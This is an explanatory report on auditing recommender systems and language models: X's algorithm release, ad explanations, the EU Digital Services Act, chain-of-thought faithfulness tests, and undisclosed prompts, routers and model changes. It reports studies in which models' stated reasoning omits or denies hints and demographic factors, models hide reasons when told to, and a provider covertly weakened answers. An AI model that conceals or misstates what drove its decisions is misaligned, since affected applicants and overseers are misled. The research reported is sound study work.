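The rewritten code uses a transformer to predict engagement, and Li and Gao report that it still adds up weighted predictions. VentureBeat's *X open sources its algorithm* (2026) reports that the weights for those predictions were missing, and the researchers in Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026) did not think the release would help anyone trying to understand how X works. In the Leibniz Institute for Media Research's *Code of X's Algorithm Published*, Gregor Wiedemann also considers the release less transparent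 than it first appears, since a learned model now controls the selection. A preference that the model has learned is somewhere in the model's weights, not visible in the code as a programmer's rule would be.

X released much more on 13 August 2026, including the ranking weights and the systems that filter out posts that break its rules. X described the aim as letting people find out for themselves whether the platform limits their reach, according to Social Media Today. (The same article claims that X never updated the 2023 code. The repository's history shows substantial updates in July 2023 and September 2025, though that is far from the frequent updates Musk had promised.)

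X withheld its advertising code and details that could help people game the system, Bell reports in *X is testing a tool* (2026). *What's missing* (2026), an anonymous guide to the repository, lists more omissions, including the language model's prompts, the live index of posts, and the trained weights of Phoenix, which now does the scoring. The guide also reports that X replaced several severity thresholds with 9.99. An anonymous guide carries little authority, but anyone can check these items against the public code.

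One of X's strongest claims is that some outside researchers with early access trained and ran Phoenix independently, as reported in ETV Bharat's *X Open-Sources Recommendation Algorithm On GitHub And Launches In-App Shadowban Checker* (2026). Pensler's *Auf GitHub* also notes that parts of the system run outside X. This proves that the published code works. But because X's Phoenix weights are missing, a model trained by outsiders has its own weights, learned from whatever data they had. Whether that model favours paying authors doesn't show whether X's does. ETV Bharat's account doesn't mention anyone changing an author's attributes to see what happened to the score.

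The August release also came with a tool that lets users download the labels X has applied to their account and posts over the past month. X was testing the tool on a random selection of accounts at least a year old, and users need at least ten posts in the past month. Keith Coleman, X's vice president of product, suggests giving this file and the source code to a language model and asking what affects one's visibility. The answer could be right about which labels trigger which rules, but the model, like a human reader, has no access to the missing weights.

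Published weights can also go out of date quickly. After a study found that X's feed favoured posts designed to provoke anger, X's former head of product, Nikita Bier, replied that predicted replies had been the largest cause. He said that in July 2026 the company had boosted the reply prediction 15-fold for posts by friends, which reduced the problem (Engadget, *Study finds X algorithm prioritizes ragebait that disproportionately impacts Democrats*, 2026). If so, an audit in June would have measured a different system from the one running after the change.

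### A test of how much verification counts

Bekavac and Mayer suggest asking X for the scores of matched posts with the verification input switched on and off. Someone with access to the production model could run this test.

1. Draw a random sample of real feed requests, each with its viewer, its candidate posts and all the recorded inputs.
2. Score every post twice without changing anything. If the scores differ, fix the random seed or average over many runs.
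3. Pick one post in each request and switch its author's verification status. Leave the text, time, follower count, engagement history and Grok labels as they were.
4. Score the post again with the same model and weights, and record the new score and the new position in the feed.

The most useful summary is the ratio

score with verification ÷ score without verification,

averaged separately over viewers who follow the author and viewers who don't. It is directly comparable with the old multipliers of 4 and 2. A ratio of 1.3 among strangers, for example, would mean that paying still raises a post's score, by much less than in 2023. The change in position shows how often the difference would matter to a reader.

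Switching only the verified status would miss some of the benefit of paying. A verified account also gets a higher reputation score, and its engagement history may still reflect boosts it received years ago. The tester could also recalculate the reputation score and report both figures. The test starts after the system has chosen its candidates, so it can't detect a verified author's advantage at that stage.

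The 2026 model may make the test harder. PPC Land reports X's claim that it has removed hand-engineered features, which would presumably include verification status. The tester would then have no single input to switch. The model might still distinguish paying authors by their past engagement or account identity, so the tester would have to swap one author for another who is as similar as possible except for paying.

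People outside X could run a cruder experiment. They could recruit a few hundred users who don't pay, buy subscriptions for a random half, and compare how many views the two groups' posts get over the following months. Random assignment would remove the main flaw in Buffer's comparison. The measured difference would include every effect of subscribing, such as readers trusting the checkmark or subscribers posting more often, so the experiment could not isolate the ranking model's effect. It could still show roughly how much buying a subscription changes the number of views a user's posts get.

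### Reasons shown beside ads and videos

Facebook and TikTok give users a reason for showing them a particular ad or video. Researchers can test that reason without access to the platform's code if they already know the facts of the case.

Andreou and colleagues tested Facebook's "Why am I seeing this?" notices in 2018 by running their own ad campaigns. They compared the characteristics they had asked Facebook to target with the explanations that recipients saw. The explanations were often incomplete. Apart from basics such as age and location, a notice listed at most one characteristic, however many the advertiser had used. Some notices also suggested characteristics that the advertiser had never specified.

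When an advertiser combined several characteristics of the same kind, Facebook appeared to name the one that most users shared. If an ad targeted people interested in both football (60 million users) and a rare illness (50,000 users), the notice would mention only football, which does less than the illness to explain why this person is among the few who see the ad. An advertiser could therefore hide a sensitive interest by adding a very common one. Like the Google settings page that AdFisher tested, the notice gave a real reason but left out the one a user would most want to know about.

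Mousavi and colleagues tested TikTok's explanations for showing videos, using automated accounts whose entire history they controlled. TikTok's reasons sometimes referred to things an account had never done, such as commenting on similar videos. A single case like this refutes the explanation, without a control group or a p-value, because behaviour that never happened can't have influenced the choice of video. But the method exposes only false statements about the user. It can't refute a reason such as "this video is popular in your country", which may be true but have played no part in the choice, and it doesn't show why TikTok chose the video.

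### Google Search: disclosure without a test

The most important disclosures about Google Search came from a court case and a leak. For years, Google's representatives had played down the idea that clicks on search results affect later rankings. In the US government's 2023 antitrust trial against the company, Pandu Nayak, a Google vice president responsible for search, testified about Navboost, a system that uses records of past clicks to help rank pages.

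In May 2024, internal documentation for a Google programming interface became public. It described more than 14,000 attributes, including several kinds of click, a measure of a site's authority, and data from the Chrome browser. Google confirmed that the documents were genuine, but a spokesman told The Verge that people should not draw conclusions about Search from "out-of-context, outdated, or incomplete information".

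That reply is partly convincing as a response to the leak. The leaked documents list attributes that Google's systems can store, but they give no weights, and some of the attributes may be leftovers like the 36 parameters in X's code. Nobody outside Google can run a reachability check to find out. The reply is much less convincing about clicks, because a senior Google employee had already testified under oath that the company used them.

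Outsiders had long suspected that Google used clicks to rank results but had no good way to prove it. Like the journalists who studied Amazon's search results, they could not change one property of a page and hold the rest fixed, because the record of clicks was inside Google. They could have arranged for many people to click on a result, but Google might well have discounted the sudden burst as manipulation, so a failed test would have proved little.

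### What European law requires platforms to disclose

The EU's Digital Services Act gives outsiders two ways to learn how platforms rank content without a trial or a leak. Article 27 requires platforms to provide a general account of their main ranking parameters. Article 38 requires very large platforms, those with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU, to also offer at least one version of their recommendations that does not rely on profiling. A user can compare this version with the profiled one to see what difference profiling makes, but not which part of the profile is responsible.

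Article 27 doesn't require source code or exact weights, but whether a platform has complied can depend on the weights. X could hardly deny that verification is a main parameter if it multiplies scores by 4, but may leave it out if it changes them by 1%. Bekavac and Mayer make a similar point about X's evergreen content. Selection of that content would plausibly count as a main parameter if the extra channels were active, but they are off by default in the published code. A regulator would therefore have to measure a factor's influence before it could call the omission a breach.

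The other is access, under Article 40. Regulators can require a very large platform to explain the design and logic of its recommender system. Vetted researchers can request non-public data needed to assess systemic risks, such as harm to minors or to elections. The article neither names nor excludes source code. Bekavac and Mayer propose using their dead ends as a list of things to request, including the production values of the weights, the prompts behind Grok's labels, and a record of which pipelines X actually runs. Such a request could also include the matched-post test, which X could run without handing over the model.

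Many researchers rely instead on the interfaces through which platforms supply public data, which have their own documentation. In *Forgetful by Design?* (2025), Rieder and colleagues audited YouTube's search interface by repeating eleven queries every week for six months. The number of videos they could find from a given period fell sharply within 20 to 60 days of publication, though the videos may still have been on YouTube. YouTube's documentation did not mention this drop. A researcher who collected data two months after an election could mistake it for a lack of interest in the subject.

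Efstratiou (2025), in *I'm Sorry Dave, I'm Afraid I Can't Return That*, ran identical queries on the same interface for 12 weeks and also found inconsistencies that YouTube had not officially documented. The interface seemed to return a random selection of videos that depended on how popular the topic was at the time, and it may have favoured shorter and more popular videos. Because two separate studies found instability, the problem probably doesn't come from one team's choice of queries.

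TikTok's documentation gave a more specific delay for its research interface, which made it easier to test. It said that new videos could take up to 48 hours to become available. *TikTok's Research API* (2025) collected the first 100 videos shown on TikTok's German feed each day for a week in May 2025, then looked up other videos by the same creators. Lookups still often failed up to 72 hours after a video was posted. Even among videos at least three days old, the interface returned all ten sampled videos for only 69.3% of creators, and none for 1.5%. These figures exclude users whose region was Canada, for whom the interface returned nothing.

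Gaps of this kind matter for every audit that relies on the data, because a tester may mistake a fault in the interface for an effect of the recommender. They may also have legal consequences. In December 2025, the European Commission fined X €120 million for three breaches of the Digital Services Act. The breaches concerned researchers' access to data, the platform's archive of advertisements, and the paid checkmark, but not how X ranks posts. The Commission considered the checkmark deceptive because it looks like proof of identity.

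## Language models whose stated reasons omit what moved them

A language model can act as a decision system on its own. It reads a CV or a loan application as ordinary text and usually writes out some reasoning, called a chain of thought, before giving its decision. Unlike a model card, which describes a system in general, a chain of thought comes with each decision and appears to explain it. It is therefore a kind of documentation that a tester can check like any other.

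A model's explanation of its answer is unfaithful if a factor changes the answer and the explanation doesn't cite that factor as a reason. Testers have to intervene on the factor to show that it changed the answer. They also have to judge whether the explanation cites it, and researchers disagree about what counts as citing.

The reasoning is also part of the system, because the model bases its answer partly on the text it has already written. In 2023, Lanham and colleagues cut the reasoning of Claude models short, added mistakes to it and paraphrased it, and found that how much the answers depended on it varied greatly between tasks. Even reasoning that does affect the answer can be unfaithful, since a factor it doesn't mention may have influenced which arguments the model wrote down.

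### Planted hints

In a widely used test introduced in 2023, Turpin and colleagues added misleading features to prompts, such as a remark that an expert favoured a certain answer. These features shifted the models' answers but didn't appear in the models' stated reasoning.

In 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, applied the test to models trained to reason at length. It put six kinds of hint into multiple-choice questions. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its reasoning 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, did so 39% of the time. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it.

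Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, repeated the test on 12 models with public weights. Each model answered 498 questions without a hint, then again with a hint pointing to a wrong answer. Young counted a hint as influential if the model switched to the hinted answer, which happened 10,276 times with the five kinds of hint that consist of added text. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, then judged whether the reasoning had relied on the hint. By this measure, the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of cases overall, with rates ranging from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Larger models did not clearly acknowledge hints more often than smaller ones.

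Young also tried a more lenient method, which searched for keywords and sent only the unclear cases to a panel of three models.

| Hint | Cases | Acknowledged, by Claude's judgment | Acknowledged, by keywords and panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model gave this answer before | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor favours this answer | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| An answer key appears in the question's data | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
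| The automatic grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| The answer comes from unauthorised access | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |

Young concludes that models are least open about hints that apply social pressure, but that conclusion depends on the judging method. The professor's opinion has the second-lowest rate by one method and the highest by the other. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026) reports that a keyword search alone gives an overall rate of 74.4% on the same cases, between the other two methods' 69.7% and 82.6%. Results also vary between studies. Young's figure for DeepSeek-R1 is 74.8%, nearly twice Anthropic's, perhaps because Young's hints were more explicit.

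Young ran each question only once without a hint, so a model about equally likely to give either of two answers could have switched to the hinted one by chance. In that case, reasoning that left out the hint would be accurate. This is probably a small problem, because Young used the setting that makes answers most repeatable.

The person affected by a decision may see only the final answer, without the reasoning before it. In a rough keyword count, Young found words related to the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning but only 28.6% of the answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. Young describes this as suppression, though short answers also leave less room to mention the hint.

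*Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies* (August 2026) measures how much a monitor gains from reading a model's reasoning. Models from eight families received cues about a preference, either from the user or through a tool, and the monitor, GPT-5.6-Luna, tried to detect when they had adopted it. The score is the chance that the monitor ranks a case of adoption above a case without it, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. GPT-5.6-Luna scored 0.71 to 0.73 when it saw both the behaviour and the reasoning. Seeing the reasoning raised the score by only 0.010 to 0.019 when the cue came from the user, and had no clear benefit when the cue came through a tool.

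### Hiring decisions that flipped without a mention

A model may mention a hint about an answer key because such a hint is unusual in a question. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, tested factors that occur in real decisions. They gave language models IT workers' CVs and varied signals of race and gender, such as the name. Every prompt included an instruction not to discriminate.

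With a simple prompt, the instruction almost eliminated the gaps between groups. The gaps returned when the researchers added details of a real company or told the model to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Interview rates then differed by up to 12 percentage points, always in favour of Black candidates over white ones and women over men.

Karvonen and Marks examined 63 CVs for which changing the demographic signal had flipped Claude Sonnet 4's decision. The model's reasoning did not mention race or gender in any of these cases. With 63 cases, the true rate of mentions could be as high as about 5%, but that is far below the rates at which models mention planted hints.

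The researchers also altered the internals of models with public weights. They averaged each model's activations for text about Black people and for text about white people, and took the difference as a direction, u, that represents race. They then moved every activation v to the midpoint b between the two groups along that direction:

new v = v − (v · u − b)u.

This is like replacing a component with its average, but it changes only one direction in the model's state. Setting the direction to zero instead left the Gemma 3 models unable to give valid answers. With both race and gender neutralised, the gaps fell below 2.5 points, and usually below 1. That is good evidence that the models' internal representation of these traits was driving the decisions.

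The method also helps show whether a model infers race from a college or responds only to the college itself, which the test of Upstart's lending model left open. Karvonen and Marks found that models favoured candidates who listed a historically Black college, such as Howard, over those who listed a comparable college, such as Georgetown. Neutralising the race direction, which they had derived from separate text, reduced this gap too, so the models were probably inferring race from the college.

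### A search for uncited factors

Karvonen and Marks chose in advance to test race and gender. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, automated both the choice of factors and the test. Their pipeline needs only a set of applications and the ability to query the model.

1. It sorts the applications into ten groups by similarity and shows three from each group to o3, an OpenAI model. From these 30 applications alone, without seeing any decisions, o3 proposes factors that might sway a biased reader.
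2. A second model writes two versions of each application, one with the factor and one without it. A third model rates a sample of these pairs, and the pipeline drops the factor unless at least 75% of them change little or nothing else.
3. The tested model decides a sample of the original applications. The pipeline drops any factor that the reasoning cites in more than 30% of them.
4. The tested model decides both versions of each application, in growing batches. The pipeline counts how often the decision flips in each direction, and how often the reasoning cites the factor when it does.

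The pipeline reports a factor if the flips favour one version significantly more often than the other by McNemar's test and the reasoning cites the factor in no more than 30% of the flipped pairs. Repeating a fact from the application doesn't count as citing it, but dismissing it as irrelevant does.

Testing many factors produces false alarms. For Claude Sonnet 4 on loans, 84 factors reached the statistical test, and at the usual 5% cutoff about four would pass by chance. The pipeline therefore divides the cutoff by the number of factors, which lowers it to about 0.0006. Checking the results after every batch adds more chances for false alarms, so the early cutoffs are far stricter. Halfway through the data, a factor needs a p-value of about 0.000001. The pipeline also abandons factors with less than a 1% chance of reaching significance. Stopping early saved about a third of the cost, which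 came to roughly $5,000 for the whole study.

### What the pipeline found in seven models

Arcuschin and colleagues ran the pipeline on 1,336 job applications, 2,500 loan applications and 1,500 university applications. It reported 52 uncited factors.

| Model | Hiring | Loans | Admissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 6 | 2 | 4 |
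| Grok 4.1 Fast | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| QwQ-32B | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 | 3 | 1 |

The total counts some biases several times. Claude's six factors in hiring, for example, are four ways of signalling gender and two of signalling race. In the models other than Grok, every gender effect favoured women and every effect of race, ethnicity or religion favoured the minority; the paper gives no such breakdown for Grok. Arcuschin and colleagues suggest that safety training may have overcorrected, but say they have no direct evidence for this.

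The pipeline also reported three factors that Karvonen and Marks had not tested. QwQ-32B favoured job candidates who spoke Spanish, although the job didn't require it. In loan decisions, both Gemma models favoured applications written in a formal tone. Those two models and Gemini favoured applications written in good English.

Much larger effects were left off the list because the reasoning mentioned them. Living near the job, for example, raised the acceptance rate by 20 points, and the reasoning mentioned location in every flipped pair. The reasoning can also mention a factor often in one task and rarely in another. Good English raised acceptance by 21.5 points in a hiring test, and the reasoning mentioned it 79% of the time. In a loan test, it raised Gemma 3 12B's approvals by 3.5 points, and the reasoning mentioned it in 1% of flipped pairs.

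Grok's short list doesn't mean it was less biased. A race-related factor appeared in its reasoning for 67.5% of ordinary university applications, compared with 6% for GPT-4.1, so the pipeline dropped that factor at the third step. In loan decisions, Grok sometimes noted an applicant's background and called it irrelevant. The pipeline counts that as citing the factor, even though the remark would be false if the background had affected the decision.

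All seven models date from 2025, so the results may not hold for newer ones.

### One sentence about religion

One of Claude Sonnet 4's loan decisions changed with a single sentence about the applicant's religion. Claude rejected one version, saying the applicant's debt was too high relative to income. It approved the other, saying the applicant's creditworthiness outweighed the same debt ratio. Neither explanation mentioned religion. A lender who copied the first explanation into a refusal notice would be giving a reason that applied equally to the application Claude approved.

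One pair proves little, because Arcuschin and colleagues ran the models at a setting that makes answers vary at random. Over 2,500 applications, Claude approved the minority-religion version 3.7 percentage points more often, with a p-value of about 0.0000009. These figures imply that roughly 355 pairs flipped, about 224 in favour of the minority religion and 131 against, since

(224 − 131)/2,500 ≈ 0.037.

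Claude's reasoning cited religion in 12.4% of the flipped pairs. The 131 flips in the other direction suggest that many flips were random. If chance caused about as many in each direction, religion accounts for only the remaining 93, or 26% of the total. If a model's reasoning cited religion in exactly those cases, the pipeline would still report it as silent, because 26% is below the 30% limit. By this estimate, Claude's reasoning cited religion about half as often as it should have. But if religion was a factor in every application, candid reasoning would cite it much more often than 26% of the time.

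(The sample may have been smaller than 2,500. An appendix marks the test as stopped early and gives a confidence interval from 0.4 to 7.0 points, which is too wide for 2,500 pairs. With 1,500 pairs, the same p-value would imply about 130 flips, and religion's share would rise to 43%.)

The result for ethnicity is stronger. Across 1,490 pairs, Claude approved applicants described as belonging to a minority 6.0 percentage points more often. By the same calculation, ethnicity accounts for about 60% of the flips, but the reasoning cited it in only 1.7% of them. In one pair, the applicant was a janitor who reported an income of $156,564. Claude found the income implausible and suspected fraud when the application described him as Caucasian, but called the same income strong and approved the loan when it described him as African American.

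### Small effects and imperfect checks

The reported effects range from 1.5 to 6.0 percentage points. A 3-point effect changes the outcome for about 30 in every 1,000 applicants, which is a lot for a large screening system. Arcuschin and colleagues describe their estimates as lower bounds because their strict cutoffs exclude borderline cases. That is a good reason to think they missed some biases, but not that they underestimated the ones they found, because estimates inflated by chance are more likely to pass a strict cutoff.

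The published confidence intervals use a formula for two separate groups of applicants, although each application served as its own comparison. For the religion effect, the formula for pairs gives an interval of about 2.2 to 5.2 points, much narrower than the published 0.4 to 7.0. The wrong formula is mostly why only 35 of the 52 intervals (67%) exclude zero, so McNemar's test is the better guide to whether an effect exists.

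A more serious weakness is that the pipeline relies on a language model, GPT-5-mini, to judge whether a factor has been cited. Two of the researchers labelled 100 examples by hand, and GPT-5-mini matched their labels on 84. Most of its errors were finding citations that weren't there, which would make the pipeline miss uncited factors more often than wrongly flag cited ones.

Arcuschin and colleagues also used the hiring data to check whether the 30% limit matters. They report that most of the significant factors had citation rates far below it. But for each model, the number of factors they call significant equals the number left after the third step of the pipeline, before any statistical test. The check therefore seems to cover every factor tested, not only those with real effects. The paper's individual examples are more reassuring, with citation rates between 1.0% and 12.4%.

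The edits may change more than the intended factor. The quality check removed 235 of 556 proposed factors. One was the length of a CV, which was removed because the longer versions also listed more achievements. One of the researchers independently rated 75 pairs on a five-point scale and came within one point of the automatic rating for 80% of them. Some flawed edits still passed the check. In the paper's example of formal tone, the casual applicant wants a loan for a holiday to "just relax and have some great times", while the formal one wants to take his family. The edit therefore changed more than tone, and a lender might care about the difference, reasonably or not.

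Even a clean edit can be ambiguous. Speaking Spanish, for example, is a skill, but it may also suggest ethnicity. When the researchers tested four languages on four other models, Spanish raised acceptance by 3.5 to 5.0 points, while French and German had little effect. This suggests that the models were responding to ethnicity, although each comparison used only 200 pairs and none met the corrected threshold for statistical significance.

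To see how the edits affected the results, Arcuschin and colleagues had them rewritten three times for nine hiring factors and tested each version on Gemma 3 12B. No effect changed direction, and the estimates typically varied by less than a point. But the effects of the four factors the pipeline had reported in earlier runs averaged 1.6 points, while those of the five it had not reported averaged 2.0. A factor's absence from the list is therefore weak evidence that it doesn't matter. The list also varied when they repeated the whole search on loans, with gender coming up in all five runs but minority ethnicity in only two.

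The researchers also planted biases, as Liu and Yang did with clinical models. They instructed Gemma 3 27B always to approve one group of applicants and reject the other, and either to hide the reason or state it openly. The pipeline found 34 of the 40 hidden biases and correctly left out all 40 open ones. It missed the other six because GPT-5-mini classified them as cited in the reasoning. These results show that the method works for strong biases, but they provide little evidence about effects of 3 points. The planted factors also came from the pipeline's own list, so the experiment couldn't test whether o3 would generate a factor that nobody had proposed.

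### Silence and concealment

All these tests compare a model's decisions with its stated reasoning, so they can show that a factor changed a decision and that the reasoning didn't mention it, but not that the model was hiding anything.

The omission may have an innocent explanation. An applicant's religion could make a model give more weight to the debt ratio without being a separate consideration that the text could report. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning a hint. An account can describe some real steps and leave out others, but by the standard used for other documentation, it still contains an omission, and a reader who relied on it would be wrong about what would change the decision.

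A model may also omit a reason because it was told to, and someone who sees only its answers and reasoning may be unable to tell. Arcuschin and colleagues had GPT-3.5-turbo, an older OpenAI model, agree or disagree with political statements while answering as a Republican. This raised its rate of agreement by 19.4 points, and the identity appeared in its reasoning 18% of the time. When they also told it to keep the identity out of its reasoning, the identity never appeared there, but the effect on its answers was 23.4 points.

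Some omissions look selective. In a study by Cornish and Rogers that Young cites, DeepSeek-R1 solved 445 logic puzzles, some with hints. Its reasoning reported 94.6% of the harmful hints but fewer than 2% of the helpful ones. Training that rewards a model for flagging bad information could produce this pattern without any aim to deceive.

Models sometimes deny an influence rather than just omit it. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) cites earlier work in which models used a hint to answer a question but wrote that they saw none. A false denial is worse documentation than an omission because a reader may rely on it, but neither establishes that the model intended to deceive. Finding out whether a model has a hidden objective takes a different kind of test.

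## Undisclosed instructions, routing and model changes in language-model services

The tests of stated reasoning in hiring and lending sent each application straight to a named model. A chatbot user instead sends a message to a service, of which the model is only one part. The operator usually puts standing instructions, called a system prompt, before the user's message. A router may choose which of several models answers. Search tools fetch text for the model to read, and filters can block a request or a reply. The operator also decides how to run the model and may quantise it, which means storing each weight with fewer digits. This makes the model cheaper to run and slightly changes its output.

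Any of these parts can be a driver, and a model card can describe the model accurately without mentioning them.

### Grok's instructions about Musk and Trump

In February 2025, users of Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI that also labels posts on X, noticed a new line in its system prompt. Nolan (2025) reports in *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* that the line instructed Grok to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, replied that an employee had added it without asking anyone, that the company had removed it once people pointed it out, and that Musk was not involved. He also argued that the episode showed the value of letting users see the prompt. But The Decoder's *xAI alters Grok chatbot to shield Elon Musk from misinformation claims* (2025) points out that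 the prompt included an instruction never to display it. Babuschkin said that instruction was meant to keep the prompt from appearing in replies by accident.

The line shows what someone at xAI wanted Grok to do, but not how much it changed Grok's answers, because a model may follow an instruction only some of the time. To measure the effect, a tester would have to ask the same questions many times with and without the line.

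In April, Grok stopped naming Musk and Trump as the biggest spreaders of misinformation on X and began answering that the question was hard to settle. The Decoder found the same change in Grok 2 and Grok 3, however it phrased the question, and inferred that xAI had made the change deliberately. The matching change suggests a shared cause, such as a new instruction, but xAI could also have retrained both models.

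### The unauthorised change of May 2025

On 14 May 2025, Grok's account on X began answering unrelated questions with remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa. According to Newsday (2025), users had asked about baseball, video games and the renaming of a streaming service. Jen Golbeck, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, posted a photo from a dog show with the question "is this true?" and got a reply about attacks on white farmers. She concluded that someone had hard-coded the response, because chatbot answers normally vary but Grok's kept making nearly identical points.

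Grok's answers stayed on the same topic when users changed the question, so the topic must have come from somewhere else in the system. The behavior started suddenly, which suggested a recent change, but outsiders could not tell from the replies whether xAI had altered the model or its instructions. xAI blamed an "unauthorized modification" to the bot's prompt on X that directed it to give a specific response on a political topic. IT-Online reports that xAI then promised to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, prevent employees from changing them without review, and monitor Grok's answers around the clock.

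### Searches for Musk's opinions

Two months later, several users found that the new Grok 4 looked up Musk's posts when they asked about subjects such as abortion and immigration, according to The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025). In *Grok* (2025), the programmer Simon Willison describes asking the model which side it supported in the conflict between Israel and Palestine and requesting a one-word answer. Grok displays some of the steps it takes, and these included a search for Musk's posts on the subject. It answered "Israel". Another user reported that Grok had searched for its own earlier statements and answered "Palestine".

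When Willison changed "who do you support" to "who should one support", Grok ran five searches and, despite the one-word limit, wrote a long answer with a table of arguments for each side. This suggests that asking for Grok's own opinion affected its response, although a few runs are weak evidence.

The system prompt that Willison read did not mention Musk, and it instructed the model to look for sources representing all sides of a controversy. But it did identify the model as Grok 4, built by xAI, and the model had presumably learned in training that Musk owns xAI. Willison's best guess was that the model connected these facts and that nobody had intended the result. xAI gave much the same explanation on 15 July, then added a line to the published prompt requiring Grok to rely on its own analysis instead of the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok.

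If that explanation is right, someone could have read every instruction and still missed the cause of this behaviour. The repair is consistent with the explanation, since a new instruction can suppress behaviour that no instruction caused. The displayed steps show that Grok consulted Musk's posts, but not that the posts changed its answer. To find out, a tester would need to repeat the question many times with and without Musk's posts in the search results.

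### Whether the published prompt is the one that runs

A company may be running a different prompt from the one it publishes, just as it may be running different source code. In July 2025 xAI blamed a series of antisemitic posts by Grok partly on a line in the system prompt about not being afraid to offend people who are politically correct. Willison, in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, points out that this line appears nowhere in the history of xAI's published prompts. The company was updating the public copy by hand.

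A chatbot's own account of its instructions is unreliable. Grok 4 Heavy, a more expensive version of Grok 4, once appeared to reveal its prompt, but Willison notes that it may have found the ordinary Grok 4's prompt through a web search.

### ChatGPT's safety router

In September 2025, ChatGPT users found that some of their messages were being answered by a different model from the one they had selected. *Analysis of a Previously Undisclosed Safety Router in OpenAI's GPT Models*, an independent write-up, traces the discovery to an investigation posted on X on 27 September. The evidence was a reference to an undocumented model, gpt-5-chat-safety, in telemetry, the usage data that an app records. This is better evidence of a model switch than a change in tone, which a new instruction or chance could also produce.

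Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, responded the next day in a statement that Willison (2025) reproduces. He explained that OpenAI was testing a router that could switch to a reasoning model or a version of GPT-5 when a conversation touched on sensitive and emotional topics. The router chose a model separately for each message, and ChatGPT would name the active model if asked. OpenAI had announced routing of this kind earlier that month but, according to The Decoder, had described it as a safeguard for moments of "acute distress". The documentation therefore mentioned the router but described its scope too narrowly. A reader of the announcement could reasonably have expected an ordinary conversation about a break-up to stay with the model they had chosen.

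TechRadar's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers* reports that users couldn't turn the router off or easily see when it had acted. The forum thread *Behavior regression in GPT-4o narrative and psychological depth (Oct 2025)* (2025) quotes OpenAI's later description of a note, "Used GPT-5", beneath some routed replies.

A note is more useful than having to ask, and perhaps more reliable. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, asked several models with public weights to identify themselves. The answers gave at most a family name and a developer, and fewer than 5% of questions about size or quantisation got a correct answer. When a system prompt falsely identified other models as Meta's Llama, their answers usually repeated the claim. ChatGPT's answer may come from the router and so could be accurate, but a user can't check.

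Outsiders can also lose the data they use to detect routing. In March 2026, data showing the search queries behind ChatGPT's answers disappeared from its web interface when OpenAI released a new model. Search Engine Journal's *The Shortcut Behind Some AI Optimization Tools* (2026) reports that nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the company had removed the data on purpose.

### Changes that providers disclose

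Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with two safeguards that gave users different information. Under one of them, when a filter detects certain sensitive content, the service passes the request to a less capable model, Opus 4.8. Anthropic says it notifies the user, and the data returned with the answer includes the name of the model that ran, according to the Taiwanese news site 蕃新聞's *AI模型名實不符引關注 恐衝擊服務合約及法律證據* (2026).

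The other safeguard applied to requests about developing advanced language models. Anthropic said in its system card, the technical report that accompanied the model, that it would make Fable 5 less effective on these requests without telling the user. AI researchers and developers accused the company of "secret sabotage" (Goldman, 2026, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*). Within days, Anthropic apologised and said it would make the safeguard visible (Willison, 2026, *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*).

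The system card had disclosed the safeguard, so the documentation was accurate in that respect. But a researcher who got a poor answer could not tell whether she had reached the limit of the model's ability or triggered the safeguard. Any measurement of the model's skill on that subject would have had the same problem.

A provider can also serve a different model under the same name. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, announced that from 14 September 2026 it would answer every request for its V4 Pro model with V4.1 Flash, a smaller model, until it released V4.1 Pro, for which it gave no date. The AI Downside's *DeepSeek Is Retiring V4 Pro and Routing You to Flash* (2026) notes that customers pay Flash's lower price and need not change their software, and that DeepSeek says Flash did better on the company's own tests. A lender that had checked V4 Pro for bias would still have to repeat the check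 on Flash.

### Testing for a change that nobody announced

Many companies sell access to the same public models, such as Meta's Llama, and a customer usually can't see whether a company has altered the weights. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, devised a way to test for such changes. The tester sends each prompt many times to both the service and a copy of the original model, with the same settings, then checks whether the two sets of answers could have come from the same model.

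Because one model can answer the same prompt differently each time, the test compares how well answers match within each set and between the sets:

distance = average match within the reference set + average match within the service's set − 2 × average match between the sets.

The match between two answers to a prompt is the number of positions where they have the same token (a word or part of a word). If the service's answers and the reference answers come from the same distribution, a service answer should match a reference answer about as well as two reference answers match each other. The distance between the two sets, called the maximum mean discrepancy, will then be close to zero.

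Suppose a prompt asks for the weather in two words, and the tester collects four answers from each source.

| Source | Answers |
|---|---|
| Reference weights | very cold, very cold, very cold, very warm |
| Service | quite cold, quite cold, quite cold, quite warm |

Any two reference answers share their first word, and in three of the six possible pairs they also share the second, so the average match is 1.5. The same is true of the service's answers. A reference answer and a service answer never share the first word, and they share the second in 10 of 16 pairs, for an average of 0.625. Therefore

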